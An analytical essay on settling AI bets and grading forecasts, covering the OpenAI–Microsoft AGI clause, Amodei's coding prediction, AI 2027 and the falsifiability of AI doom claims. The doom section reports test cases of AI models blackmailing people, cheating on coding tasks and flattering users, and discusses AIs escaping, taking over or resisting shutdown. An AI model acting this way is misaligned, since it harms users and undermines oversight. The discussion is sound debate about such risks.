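These rules had already proved useful in 2014, when the chatbot Eugene Goostman made headlines for passing a Turing test. Kurzweil rejected the result, even though he stood to gain from accepting it. The conversations had lasted five minutes, and the program had excused its mistakes by posing as a 13-year-old boy writing in a second language. The rules also exclude the five-minute conversations in which people took GPT-4.5 for a human. The bet is still open. Its result will still involve some discretion, because it depends on the opinions of three people and on whether the interviewers are sharp or polite, since polite ones are easier to fool.

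A bet that Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered in 2022 required far less judgment to settle. The two researchers thought that others expected AGI too soon, and they offered even odds that no more than one event on a list would occur by 1 January 2026. The prediction market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* reproduces some of the terms. The list included a score above 80% on every subject of a broad test compiled by Hendrycks and colleagues, and a score above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator. It also included a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a robot that could do the dishes, and a training run that used $1 billion worth of hardware, according to a "credible estimate".

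Two people accepted the offer. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, although AI had not yet formally reached two of the milestones. They were right to concede early, since AI passed 90% on MATH and reached the gold-medal standard at the olympiad well before the deadline. No panel had to decide the result, and nobody had reason to suspect the verdict, because both men conceded against their own interest. Because the milestones were clear, readers argued about the proxy gap rather than the result. They questioned whether the list measured the right thing, since AI could pass several exams and still be far from AGI.

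Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, also made forecasts about the olympiad. They disagreed about how suddenly AI would improve, and in late 2021 they looked for an event on which their views differed. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at one of the olympiads from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of them.

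Christiano wrote a rule for which problem would count as the hardest, to avoid arguing about it later. It would be problem 6, the last one, unless problem 6 was geometry, or problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement). In either case, problem 3 would count instead. He would have preferred to choose after seeing the problems, but thought it better to commit to a procedure.

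In 2024 problem 3 counted as the hardest under the rule, because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. A judge with discretion would surely have picked problem 6, which only five of the roughly 600 students solved. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved problem 6 but failed problem 3. It also took up to three days on a problem, while the students get four and a half hours for three. In 2025 problem 6 was the hardest by either standard, and the leading AI systems all failed it.

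The gold medal was also disputed. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold. Three former medallists recruited by the company graded the proofs. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind objected that only the organisers had the official marking scheme, and that losing one point would have meant silver. His point was fair, though he worked for OpenAI's main rival. Google DeepMind then announced the same score for its own system, whose proofs the olympiad's coordinators had graded. The forecast required only one gold, so the dispute over OpenAI's graders no longer affected it, and the result favoured Yudkowsky by about two to one.

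### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Bettors usually risk a few thousand dollars, but OpenAI and Microsoft tied rights worth billions to the arrival of AGI. They revised their method of judging its arrival several times before giving up.

The arrangement began in 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. Willison records that OpenAI said at the time it meant to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". The contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against OpenAI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract runs to 36 pages and defines AGI almost word for word as OpenAI's charter does. It leaves the same details unspecified, so a judge would have to supply them.

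In 2023 OpenAI's website said that the six directors on its board would determine when the company had "attained AGI", and that an AGI system would fall outside Microsoft's licence, VentureBeat reported. Three of the six were Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Suzy Fulton, a lawyer for technology start-ups, told VentureBeat that the board owed its duty to the non-profit's mission, not to investors, and that having a majority of directors without shares in the company was meant as a further safeguard. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, said it was unusual for a board to decide something so specific but saw no legal obstacle.

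Siegler calls the arrangement a huge conflict of interest. The directors may have owed their duty to humanity, but the company they ran could have recovered its technology from Microsoft by declaring AGI. OpenAI also had reasons not to declare it, since it depended on Microsoft for money and computers and would have risked a lawsuit. An outsider could check only whether the board had made a declaration, and would have learned as much from it about OpenAI's relations with Microsoft as about its models.

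Some Microsoft executives thought the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable" from the start, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that Landymore summarises in *Nonsensical Benchmark Hacking*. The Journal also reported that Microsoft signed because it was so far behind in AI. In 2023 the two companies added a second test, for "sufficient AGI". OpenAI would pass if its systems were capable of generating the maximum profits that Microsoft and other early investors were entitled to, which The Information put at about $100 billion. Passing would have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights and let OpenAI sell through other cloud companies.

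The figure came from investment terms, not a theory of intelligence. Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 had a target return of $92 billion on its investments, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). California Insider adds that the target was to rise with inflation and by a further 20% a year from 2025 until OpenAI met it. After two such increases, the target would be about $132 billion before inflation. If the test for sufficient AGI followed the target, a machine that would have qualified in one year could have fallen short two years later.

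Press reports disagreed about what the test required. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* reported that the systems would need to *generate* the money, and noted that OpenAI did not expect an annual profit until 2029. Landymore reported that they needed only the capability to generate it. OpenAI would have had to wait years and show its accounts to meet the first version, but it could have used a sales forecast to argue that it met the second. The agreement was secret, so only the two companies and their lawyers could check the wording.

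By 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft each had reason to fear how the other would interpret the definition of AGI. At the time OpenAI alone could decide whether it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would declare this too early (Fortune, 2025). According to the Journal's sources, OpenAI's executives discussed declaring AGI on the basis of a coding agent that outdid an advanced human programmer. One occupation falls well short of "most economically valuable work". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called it "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for a company to award itself an AGI milestone. His preferred test was 10% annual growth in the world economy, according to Reuters. That standard is easy to check but very hard to meet, which also suited Microsoft.

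The companies responded to that worry by agreeing that "an independent expert panel" would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, which announced the change on 28 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft, about 20% according to Reuters, until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. It would keep its rights to models and products until 2032 with or without AGI, so a declaration could no longer immediately end its access to them.

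An independent panel was an improvement, because OpenAI could no longer settle the question just by declaring that it had built AGI. But the panel could only respond to a declaration, so OpenAI still controlled the timing, and nobody else could ask the panel whether AGI had already arrived. The announcement of the panel also included no names or criteria. Siegler wondered who was on it, and how its members would define AGI when the rest of the world, including the companies, could not.

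In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement on Microsoft's website that their contract's definition of AGI and the procedure for deciding whether it had arrived were unchanged, but they did not include the definition. Altman had said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI", according to Reuters. This was not a formal declaration, so it had no consequences for OpenAI and did not trigger a review by the panel.

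Two months later, the companies dropped the trigger. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 regardless of its technological progress, at the same percentage but up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence would last through 2032 but no longer be exclusive. Microsoft published the same terms. The new terms depend on dates and a payment cap. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, the concept the earlier contracts had relied on.

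| Version | Test | Who decided | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's board | Whether the board had declared AGI |
| 2023 addition | Able to earn early investors about $92–100 billion | OpenAI, with a lawsuit as Microsoft's remedy | Almost nothing, since the terms were secret |
| October 2025 | A contractual definition that the announcement did not include | OpenAI declared, and a panel verified | Whether the panel had confirmed AGI, but not how |
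| April 2026 | None: fixed dates and a cap on payments | Nobody has to | The dates; only the companies know the cap |

Under the April terms, the companies could still disagree about money, but no longer about what AGI means. Outsiders lost the prospect of a verdict from the panel. Even without published reasons, it would have been the first formal ruling on AGI by people other than its makers, and billions of dollars would have depended on it.

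OpenAI may have accepted a similar condition in its deal with Amazon. Reuters cites a report by The Information that part of Amazon's contribution to OpenAI's $110 billion funding round could depend on whether OpenAI goes public or achieves AGI. Altman told CNBC after the deal that OpenAI was not making new agreements that stop when AGI arrives, because he considered AGI a "near-term thing". An agreement that pays OpenAI when it achieves AGI would be consistent with that statement, and would give OpenAI a new reason to claim that AGI has arrived.

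As Bauschard (2026) points out in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, OpenAI did not officially declare AGI when Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" in September 2026. A year earlier, an official declaration would have put Microsoft's rights at stake. By the time of the launch, Microsoft had no contractual reason to object when Brockman spoke of AGI.

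## What graded predictions show

Most public forecasts about AI never had written criteria or a judge. Anyone can still grade one after its date has passed, but by then the grader knows what happened and may be tempted to read the forecast in whichever way gives the verdict they prefer.

### How to grade an old claim

Grading a prediction starts with finding its exact words and date. On 10 March 2025, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, told the Council on Foreign Relations that he thought AI would be writing 90% of "the code" in three to six months. He also said that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it (quoted from Business Insider in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026)). Six months later, an article headed *Exactly Six Months Ago, the CEO of Anthropic Said* gave the timeframe for "essentially all" as three months instead of twelve. A grader who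 relied on that article would mark Amodei wrong in June 2025 for a prediction he hadn't made.

The next step is to choose a reading of the claim before looking at the outcome. If the outcome is already well known, a grader can instead use the reading in reports from the time of the claim, because their writers couldn't have known the outcome. Three days after Amodei spoke, Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, took him to mean 90% of all code produced. A grader can also show the claim to someone who hasn't followed the story and ask what would make it true.

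Graders need "ungradable" as one of the possible results. In a survey about 2025, forecasters estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of how dangerous its models were at persuasion. OpenAI dropped the persuasion category that April, so the question has no answer, as Epoch AI records. Other claims are ungradable because their authors hedged. If graders left those out, someone who made nine claims too vague to fail and one that came true would have a perfect record.

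A forecaster's score also depends on how partly correct predictions are counted. The State of AI Report (2026) graded ten of its own predictions from 2025 and recorded two hits, five partial hits and three misses. That is 70% correct if partial hits count and 20% if they don't. Some of its open predictions for the coming year will be easy to grade, such as an AI-led cyberattack that steals a leading lab's model, but one consists only of the words "AGI 2027", without a test for whether AGI has arrived.

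### Twelve predictions about 2025

Jessica Taylor collects predictions about AI every year and grades the old ones. Her review, *2025 in AI predictions*, grades twelve predictions about 2025 made between 2023 and 2025.

| Taylor's verdict | Number |
|---|---|
| Correct | 1 |
| Partly correct | 1 |
| False, but close | 1 |
| Mostly false, likely false, or false "in the relevant sense" | 3 |
| False | 6 |

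Gary Marcus made the correct prediction, which was that by the end of 2025 no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage. Taylor didn't grade any prediction ungradable, but she came close with Elon Musk's prediction that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human" in 2025. She marked it mostly false and noted that AI's uneven abilities made it hard to evaluate. "Ungradable" might have been fairer, since Musk didn't specify which abilities he meant.

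Nine of the ten failed predictions overestimated AI. One person expected a score of 75% on a hard benchmark called Humanity's Last Exam, but the best model got 37.2%. Another predicted that an agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. The tenth was Taylor's own prediction, in 2023, that AI would keep failing at a word puzzle or something similar that people find easy. She now writes that she underestimated progress.

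Taylor's collection of predictions doesn't establish that people in general overestimate AI. She calls it a convenience sample and says that she prefers specific predictions about the near future. She points out that striking predictions about the next year tend to come from people who expect major changes that year.

Deadlines would produce the same pattern even if people were right on average. Suppose 100 people each predict the year in which AI will reach some milestone, ten for each year from 2025 to 2034, and AI reaches it in 2030. At the end of 2029, a grader can mark only the fifty predictions whose years have passed. All fifty overestimated AI, even though the median of all 100 was almost exactly right. So Taylor's review is a reason to discount bold public claims about the next twelve months, but it doesn't show what people who made no such claims thought.

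### Amodei's 90%

Amodei gave a number and a date in his forecast, but he didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it. Taylor marked the forecast false in the relevant sense and added that the number of lines is not a relevant measure. One of her readers replied that lines are a fairly natural way to measure code, and probably what Amodei had in mind.

Amodei forecast the share of code that AI would write, and said nothing in that sentence about how much work it would save. A grader who insists on a better measure after the event is therefore grading a different forecast. Counting lines can still mislead. If a programmer keeps writing 100 lines a day while an AI adds 900, the AI is writing 90% of the code without having replaced any of hers.

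Whose code Amodei meant matters more. When Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, asked him about the prediction in October 2025, Amodei said it was "absolutely true now" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with, according to Webmatrices' *The Rolling Six Months*, which points out that the claim had quietly narrowed. He had good reason to defend the broader version if he could, but he didn't. That month, Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025) still reported the forecast alongside software engineers' doubts. As Fore read it in March, the forecast was false.

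Nearly all the evidence about Anthropic's own code comes from Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads its coding tool Claude Code, said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. He had submitted 49 sets of changes in two days, all written by Claude. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 90% of its code contributions in September. The filing is better evidence than a social media post because a misleading figure in it can have legal consequences. But September 2026 began almost a year after Amodei's deadline, so the figure can't show that his prediction came true by then.

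| Reading | By 10 September 2025 | By September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All code, everywhere | False | No reliable figure |
| Anthropic's code, by share written | Disputed | True, by Anthropic's figures |
| Finished software | False | Doubtful |

The last row reflects a study that AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) lists among the evidence on Amodei's claim. The study found that coding agents produce more code but not more finished software, because people still have to review what the agents write.

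The second half of Amodei's forecast, about "essentially all" code, can't be graded because of the word "may". Without that word, the forecast would have been true for Anthropic, going by Cherny's figure, but still false for the world. John Gruber of Daring Fireball had put the forecast's anniversary in his calendar expecting a laugh, but ended up thinking that Amodei was wrong mainly in being "too facile".

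In January 2026 Amodei predicted that AI might be six to twelve months away from doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do from end to end. Webmatrices treats this as the old prediction with a later date. That is a little unfair, because writing code is only part of an engineer's job, so the new claim is much stronger. The twelve months end in January 2027, but nobody will be able to mark the prediction wrong because it is hedged with "might" and "maybe".

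### Altman's agents

Altman's sentence about AI agents is also too hedged to grade. Without the hedges, it makes two claims about 2025 that deserve different grades: that agents would join the workforce, and that they would materially change what companies produce.

Newport argues in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that the prediction failed. He also quotes a clearer version from Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's product chief, who said ChatGPT would begin doing things in the real world in 2025, such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. OpenAI released such an agent in July 2025, and its announcement showed the agent booking a trip. But *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports that these assistants struggled to find many users.

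The claim that the first agents would join the workforce did come true in at least one occupation, programming. By September 2025 Claude Code was generating revenue at a rate of more than $500 million a year, and its usage had grown more than tenfold in three months, so companies were evidently giving it real work.

The claim about output is harder to grade because "materially" is vague. A small play-money market, *Is Sam Altman right that we will see AI agents*, required either news reports that AI had caused mass layoffs of knowledge workers, or growth above 5% in American total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital that went into it) that a recession or recovery didn't explain. Traders put the chance at 10%. Both conditions are much too strict, because agents could change the output of a thousand software companies without either happening.

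The evidence is thin even by an easier standard. In a randomised trial by METR, open-source developers took longer to complete tasks when they could use AI tools from early 2025. Anthropic's technical staff later gave a median estimate that AI had doubled their coding speed. They had newer tools, but they were guessing, and their employer sells the product. Agents may have changed what a few companies produced in 2025, but nobody has shown it. Because Altman hedged, the half of his prediction that came true also doesn't count in his favour.

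### Forecasts that were too cautious

A survey can avoid Taylor's selection problem by asking everyone the same questions. Epoch AI analysed one in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group was not sceptical about AI progress.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
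| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the top national problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The median forecast was nearly exact on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. The forecasters overestimated how much the public would worry about technology, and their biggest underestimate was of revenue.

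Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that included an OpenAI number from August 2024. By December the three companies' total was about $6.4 billion. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey and had forecast about $17 billion, also suspected the starting figure was wrong after a friend arrived at the same $6.4 billion.

The correction explains about half of the miss. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times (16/4.7). The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, so the result was 1.4 times the corrected forecast instead of 1.9 times the original one. The rest was a real underestimate of growth, because revenue grew 4.8 times in a year. Epoch AI comes to a similar view from the forecasters' written reasons. Many had assumed growth of two to three times a year, which would have fallen short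 from either baseline.

AI companies' forecasts can also be too cautious. Taylor's collection includes OpenAI's 2025 forecast that AI would be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. But OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026.

Ryan Greenblatt's forecast is more instructive because he explained it in detail. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he noted that METR's time horizons had been doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. He thought the release of o3 might have caused a one-time jump, and expected a doubling time of around 170 days for the next two years. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days.

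The difference adds up quickly. If a quantity doubles every *d* days, it grows in a year by a factor of

2^(365/*d*)

which is 4.4 for 170 days and about 10 for 110. Over two years the factors are about 20 and 100.

Greenblatt's forecast looks better if one compares the horizons themselves. He expected models to reach two working weeks, or 80 hours, around the start of 2028. Working back at 170 days per doubling gives about 15 hours for late November 2026. METR reported up to 27 hours, so his forecast was too low by a factor of about 1.8. But METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, which makes horizons harder to compare than rates. The rate could also be biased if METR timed stronger professionals on the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler found the rate robust but could not test for this.

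His two years also aren't over. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated growth at tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow to its earlier pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by reward) took up a large share of computing budgets. METR's figures showed no slowdown by November, but it could still come in 2027.

Cotra may have rejected her own forecast too early. In January 2026 she gave a median of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. In March, when a new model reached about 12 hours, she called her January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December. The reported figure in November was 27 hours, close to her original median. That result doesn't refute her second guess, which was about what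 METR would find if it could measure horizons that long, but this condition makes the guess very hard to grade.

She had also listed ten tasks for 2026, giving AI about an 80% chance of doing each of five and about a 20% chance of doing each of the others. When she reviewed the list in August, three of the easier five looked done: finishing a Pokémon game, making a simple visual novel, and solving the hardest problem at the mathematical olympiad. AI seemed to be on track to make a coherent four-minute video, and she couldn't tell whether it could organise a child's birthday party. It still couldn't do four of the harder five, including organising a wedding for 100 guests.

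The last task was to write, from scratch, a paper fit for a leading journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. Cotra first said that AI had done this. Readers objected that AI could find the proofs but couldn't explain them well enough to write the paper, so she changed her verdict to ambiguous, though she thought AI had met the requirement "in spirit". If her predictions are well calibrated, AI should complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of December, and so far she is on course for that.

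### The record of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a story about the next few years that contains many checkable numbers. In February 2026, the project graded the predictions for 2025. For each number, it divided actual progress by predicted progress, so 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. Overall, it estimated that progress was about 65% as fast as predicted.

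The average combines very different results. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the scenario's $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion by October instead of the predicted June. The scenario predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best model scored 74.5%, a gain about a fifth as large as predicted.

The 65% also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the fifteen concerned computing power, most of which was on schedule, so counting every prediction equally gives a higher mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors preferred to average by category, which gives the lower figure of 65%.

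AI Futures Project had published a graph of coding time horizons with a mistake in it. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as the model behind the graph predicted, but only 0.66 times as fast as the published curve showed. AI Futures Project reports both figures. The second is the right one for grading the prediction, because the curve was the public claim, while the first is more useful for deciding whether to trust the model.

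A changed baseline also complicated the grading of the scenario's prediction about how much AI would speed up AI research. The scenario's authors later decided that they had overestimated the speed-up at the start. If a forecast has the speed-up rising from 1.5 to 1.9, and it now stands at 1.5, there has been no progress from the original baseline. But if the true starting point was 1.1, the speed-up has risen by 0.4, as predicted. This prediction received a score of 17%, and one of the graders explained in an exchange on Second Thoughts that the score was so low mostly because of the revised starting point.

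By mid-2026, the group estimated the pace at roughly 70–90%, up from 65%. The rise is partly due to a change in which predictions it graded, because it had removed some of the older ones, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025.

In November 2026 two commentators reached opposite verdicts on the *AI 2027* scenario. One of them, Mowshowitz (2026), judged in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that reality was several months ahead of it, because METR had found that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before. The scenario had AI speeding up progress by a factor of 1.9 by the end of 2026. But METR's estimate ranged from about 1.3 to 3, and METR attributed only a majority of the acceleration to AI. If progress doubled and AI caused three-fifths of the increase, AI's speed-up was 1.6, below the scenario's 1.9. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic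 redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. He calculated that the scenario's time horizons at 80% success were more than 110 times as long as those in the companies' data. His figures imply that in September AI could reliably do tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

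Naam's comparison is a good test of whether benchmark horizons carry over to ordinary work, but a weaker test of the scenario's graph, which was about coding tasks like METR's. He also discusses the objection that some of the tasks may be impossible. That could matter a great deal, because if more than a fifth of the tasks of a given length were impossible, no AI could reach 80% at that length.

### Moved goalposts

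People move goalposts when they change what counts as success after seeing the result, as sceptics do when they fall back on "true" intelligence. The same can happen with Amodei's forecast. Someone who said in March 2025 that AI wouldn't write most of Anthropic's code for many years may now say that writing code was never the hard part of programming. The study about finished software suggests that this is true, but it was just as true in March 2025, when the sceptic could have said it.

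Taylor predicted that AI might solve her exact word puzzle but would probably fail at "something nearby that's easy for humans". She could have defended her prediction by inventing nearby puzzles until the latest model failed one, but she marked herself wrong.

Enthusiasts more often excuse a failed prediction as nearly right. *Checking in on AI-2027* notes that a model scored 82% on SWE-bench Verified at the end of September 2025, three points below the scenario's figure and a month late, and calls this "remarkably close". But a near miss should be measured against the predicted change. The forecast was for a gain of 13 points in less than five months, and a month after the deadline the model was still missing almost a quarter of that gain.

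The other excuse is that the forecaster was just early. Anyone can use it unless the event has become impossible, because it replaces the deadline with "some day". It would turn McLaughlin's failed forecast about the Millennium problems into a success. An early forecast can still be more useful than a rival's. If Amodei expected something at Anthropic within six months, a rival expected it in ten years and it took eighteen months, Amodei's view was the better guide, even though his forecast was wrong.

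The rule for changing a definition honestly also applies to revising a forecast. The forecaster records the old claim as a miss, in its original words, and makes a new one that could also fail. If the old claim instead survives because its meaning has changed, the revision is a rescue.

Greenblatt revised his forecast honestly in 2025. He wrote that he had expected somewhat more progress by then, and cut his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%. The cut may have been a mistake, given how fast AI progressed in 2026, and one reader asked at the time whether he was reading too much into a single model. But anyone can see what he changed and why. Amodei, in his answer to Benioff, rescued his prediction by narrowing it. He mentioned that some people thought the original was wrong, but he should have conceded it before defending the narrower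 claim. That claim was still worth making, since it could be false and Anthropic's later figures support it.

### Due on 31 December 2026

Several predictions in *2025 in AI predictions* fall due at the end of this year. Musk thought that digital superintelligence, which he defined as "smarter than any human at anything", might arrive in 2025 and would arrive in 2026 "for sure". Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, expected that AI would probably be able to do any job done at a screen better, faster and more cheaply than a person. Both predictions look false, though Mostaque's miss is smaller because he said "probably". Designing tests of AI is a job done at a screen, and METR found in the autumn that models were still bad at it.

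Other predictions need clearer criteria before their dates arrive. The researcher known as davidad guessed that the loop in which AI improves its own algorithms would "probably be closed" by December 2026. METR's finding about Anthropic could count as a closed loop or as one that is still closing, and the claim can't be graded unless he says which. Marcus predicted that humanoid robots for the home would be "all demo and very little product". He could still name a number of robots sold that would prove him wrong.

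Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027 has a few more months to come true. Redwood Research wrote more precise criteria for it and put the chance of meeting them in time at around 6%. If Anthropic's "we expect" meant an 80% chance, as CIA analysts would most often have read it, a failure would favour Redwood's view by almost 5 to 1, and a success would favour Anthropic's by about 13 to 1.

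## Claims that cannot be settled before the event

In January 2027, anyone will be able to grade Musk's prediction that superintelligence would arrive in 2026. A prediction that AI will kill everyone is harder to test, because nobody would be left to grade it if it came true. The people who make it want governments and companies to act beforehand, so everyone else has to judge it on the evidence available before the event. Critics say the prediction allows for no such evidence.

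### The charge against predictions of doom

The best-known prediction of this kind is the title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that AIs trained with anything like present methods will acquire goals alien to ours, and that once these AIs are more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those goals. Both men work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded.

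Matthew Barnett, who in 2023 had conceded his bet against rapid AI progress, said in an online discussion that several people at MIRI thought doom more than 80% likely this century unless the world paused AI, while he put it below 20%. He argued that a model of the world good enough to justify such confidence should also yield distinctive predictions about the years before the disaster, and that MIRI's researchers rarely offered any.

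Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue against the book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have a stake in the answer. They want the theory to make testable predictions about the weaker systems that already exist, and they agree it would be unreasonable to demand an existing unfriendly superintelligence as evidence. They found that the book's main chapter on AI's motives devotes over 2,000 words to two fictional aliens and an imaginary AI company, and cites almost no experiments.

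The book's online appendix does list some evidence. In tests, AI models have blackmailed people and cheated on programming tasks, and outside tests they have flattered users excessively and fed their delusions. The chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares say one would expect this behaviour from AIs with alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating, flattery and antisemitism are all distinctly human. Unless one side wrote down beforehand which kinds of misbehaviour its theory ruled out, readers can't use the list to decide between them.

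Barnett and colleagues also count it against the book that people rarely, if ever, catch AIs plotting to kill everyone. *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom* answers that an AI may not try unless it knows that it could escape or take over. That is a reasonable answer, but if good behaviour by weak AIs is hardly evidence against the theory, their bad behaviour can't be strong evidence for it.

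Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives doom a 50% chance and would raise this to 70% if models blackmailed people in tests, which they think is 60% likely. If the models don't blackmail anyone, they must lower their estimate to 20%, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their chances, must average to the original 50% (0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20%). Anyone whom the blackmail made more worried should therefore have been ready to become less worried without it. Their view was testable to that extent, even if they didn't describe it that way.

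Similarly, critics of MIRI can't use Yudkowsky's failed expectations to show that his theory is both unfalsifiable and refuted. They often say that he expected a small group to write a self-improving AI with clever algorithms, and that he dismissed the neural networks that succeeded. If those expectations followed from his theory, the theory was testable and did badly. If they didn't, their failure is little evidence against it.

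### Which replies succeed

One reply to the charge is that "AI will kill everyone by 2040" is falsifiable, since one person alive in 2041 would refute it. "AI will not kill everyone by 2040" could also be false, but nobody would be alive to notice. Anyone able to check the optimists' record on extinction will therefore always find it perfect, which is a good reason not to be impressed by it. This doesn't support the pessimists, and it doesn't make a prediction of extinction falsifiable if the prediction has no date.

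Defenders of MIRI also say that the charge applies equally to both sides. If both sides predict the same events until the last day, neither view is more testable before then. They compare the dispute to a fire in a room with a dog in it. Growing flames refute someone who said the fire would go out, but not someone who said it would grow and spare the dog. Likewise, MIRI's first blog post, in 2007, implied that an AI could earn money and be charismatic without a robot body, and it has held up against people who thought such machines impossible. But Barnett expects powerful AI too, so this success doesn't count against him. The reply shows that calling MIRI's view unfalsifiable doesn't support the optimists' view, but it doesn't settle who is right.

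Yudkowsky replies that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the steps before it. This is correct as a general point. Nobody can predict the second in which a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is about one in a billion billion. Similarly, a spectator watching a human play Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, can be sure that Stockfish will win without being able to guess its next move.

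We can be sure that Stockfish will beat a human because it has done so many times, but nobody has seen a superintelligence compete with humanity. Barnett objects that the comparison also assumes a contest with two sides, in which the AI wants to win and winning means killing everyone. Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, adds that a machine civilisation, unlike a chess engine, would have to move huge amounts of material around the globe and prepare a worldwide attack without anyone noticing.

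Besides, people who can predict an endpoint usually know something about the route. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where in the sky it will be next month, and a climate scientist with a forecast for 2100 also has one for 2070. So the reply shows that the ending could be predictable, but Yudkowsky and Soares still have to show that it is for AI.

The last reply, that a claim can be hard to test and still be true, is entirely correct. If being hard to test counted against the prediction of doom, it would also count against the denial of doom, and they can't both be false. Some dangers may also give no clear warning, which makes them more dangerous.

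When a claim can't be tested before the event, a more confident speaker needs a stronger argument. To get from even odds to 95%, a person needs evidence that is 19 times as likely if doom is coming as if it isn't. Observations that fit both views equally well don't change the odds, so the support has to come from reasoning about how AI works. Someone who claims only a 5% risk has much less to prove, and 5% may be enough to justify expensive precautions.

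Listeners can examine that reasoning now. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution, which selected people for reproduction but produced people who love ice cream. Barnett and colleagues think this is the wrong comparison, because evolution can change only the genome, which holds far less information than a brain, whereas training directly adjusts every connection in a neural network. They think training is more like bringing up a child, who usually absorbs the values of the surrounding culture. Researchers can test part of this disagreement on existing models by training a value into a model and checking whether it holds in situations unlike any in the training.

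### The same test for optimists and sceptics

Barnett and colleagues predict that people will make AI safe the way they made cars and planes safe, by releasing versions, watching for problems and fixing them. Yudkowsky and Soares think this stops working once an AI is strong enough to defeat humanity, because people then get no second try. Barnett and colleagues reply that AIs will spend some time being hard to shut down but unable to take over the world, as Microsoft is now.

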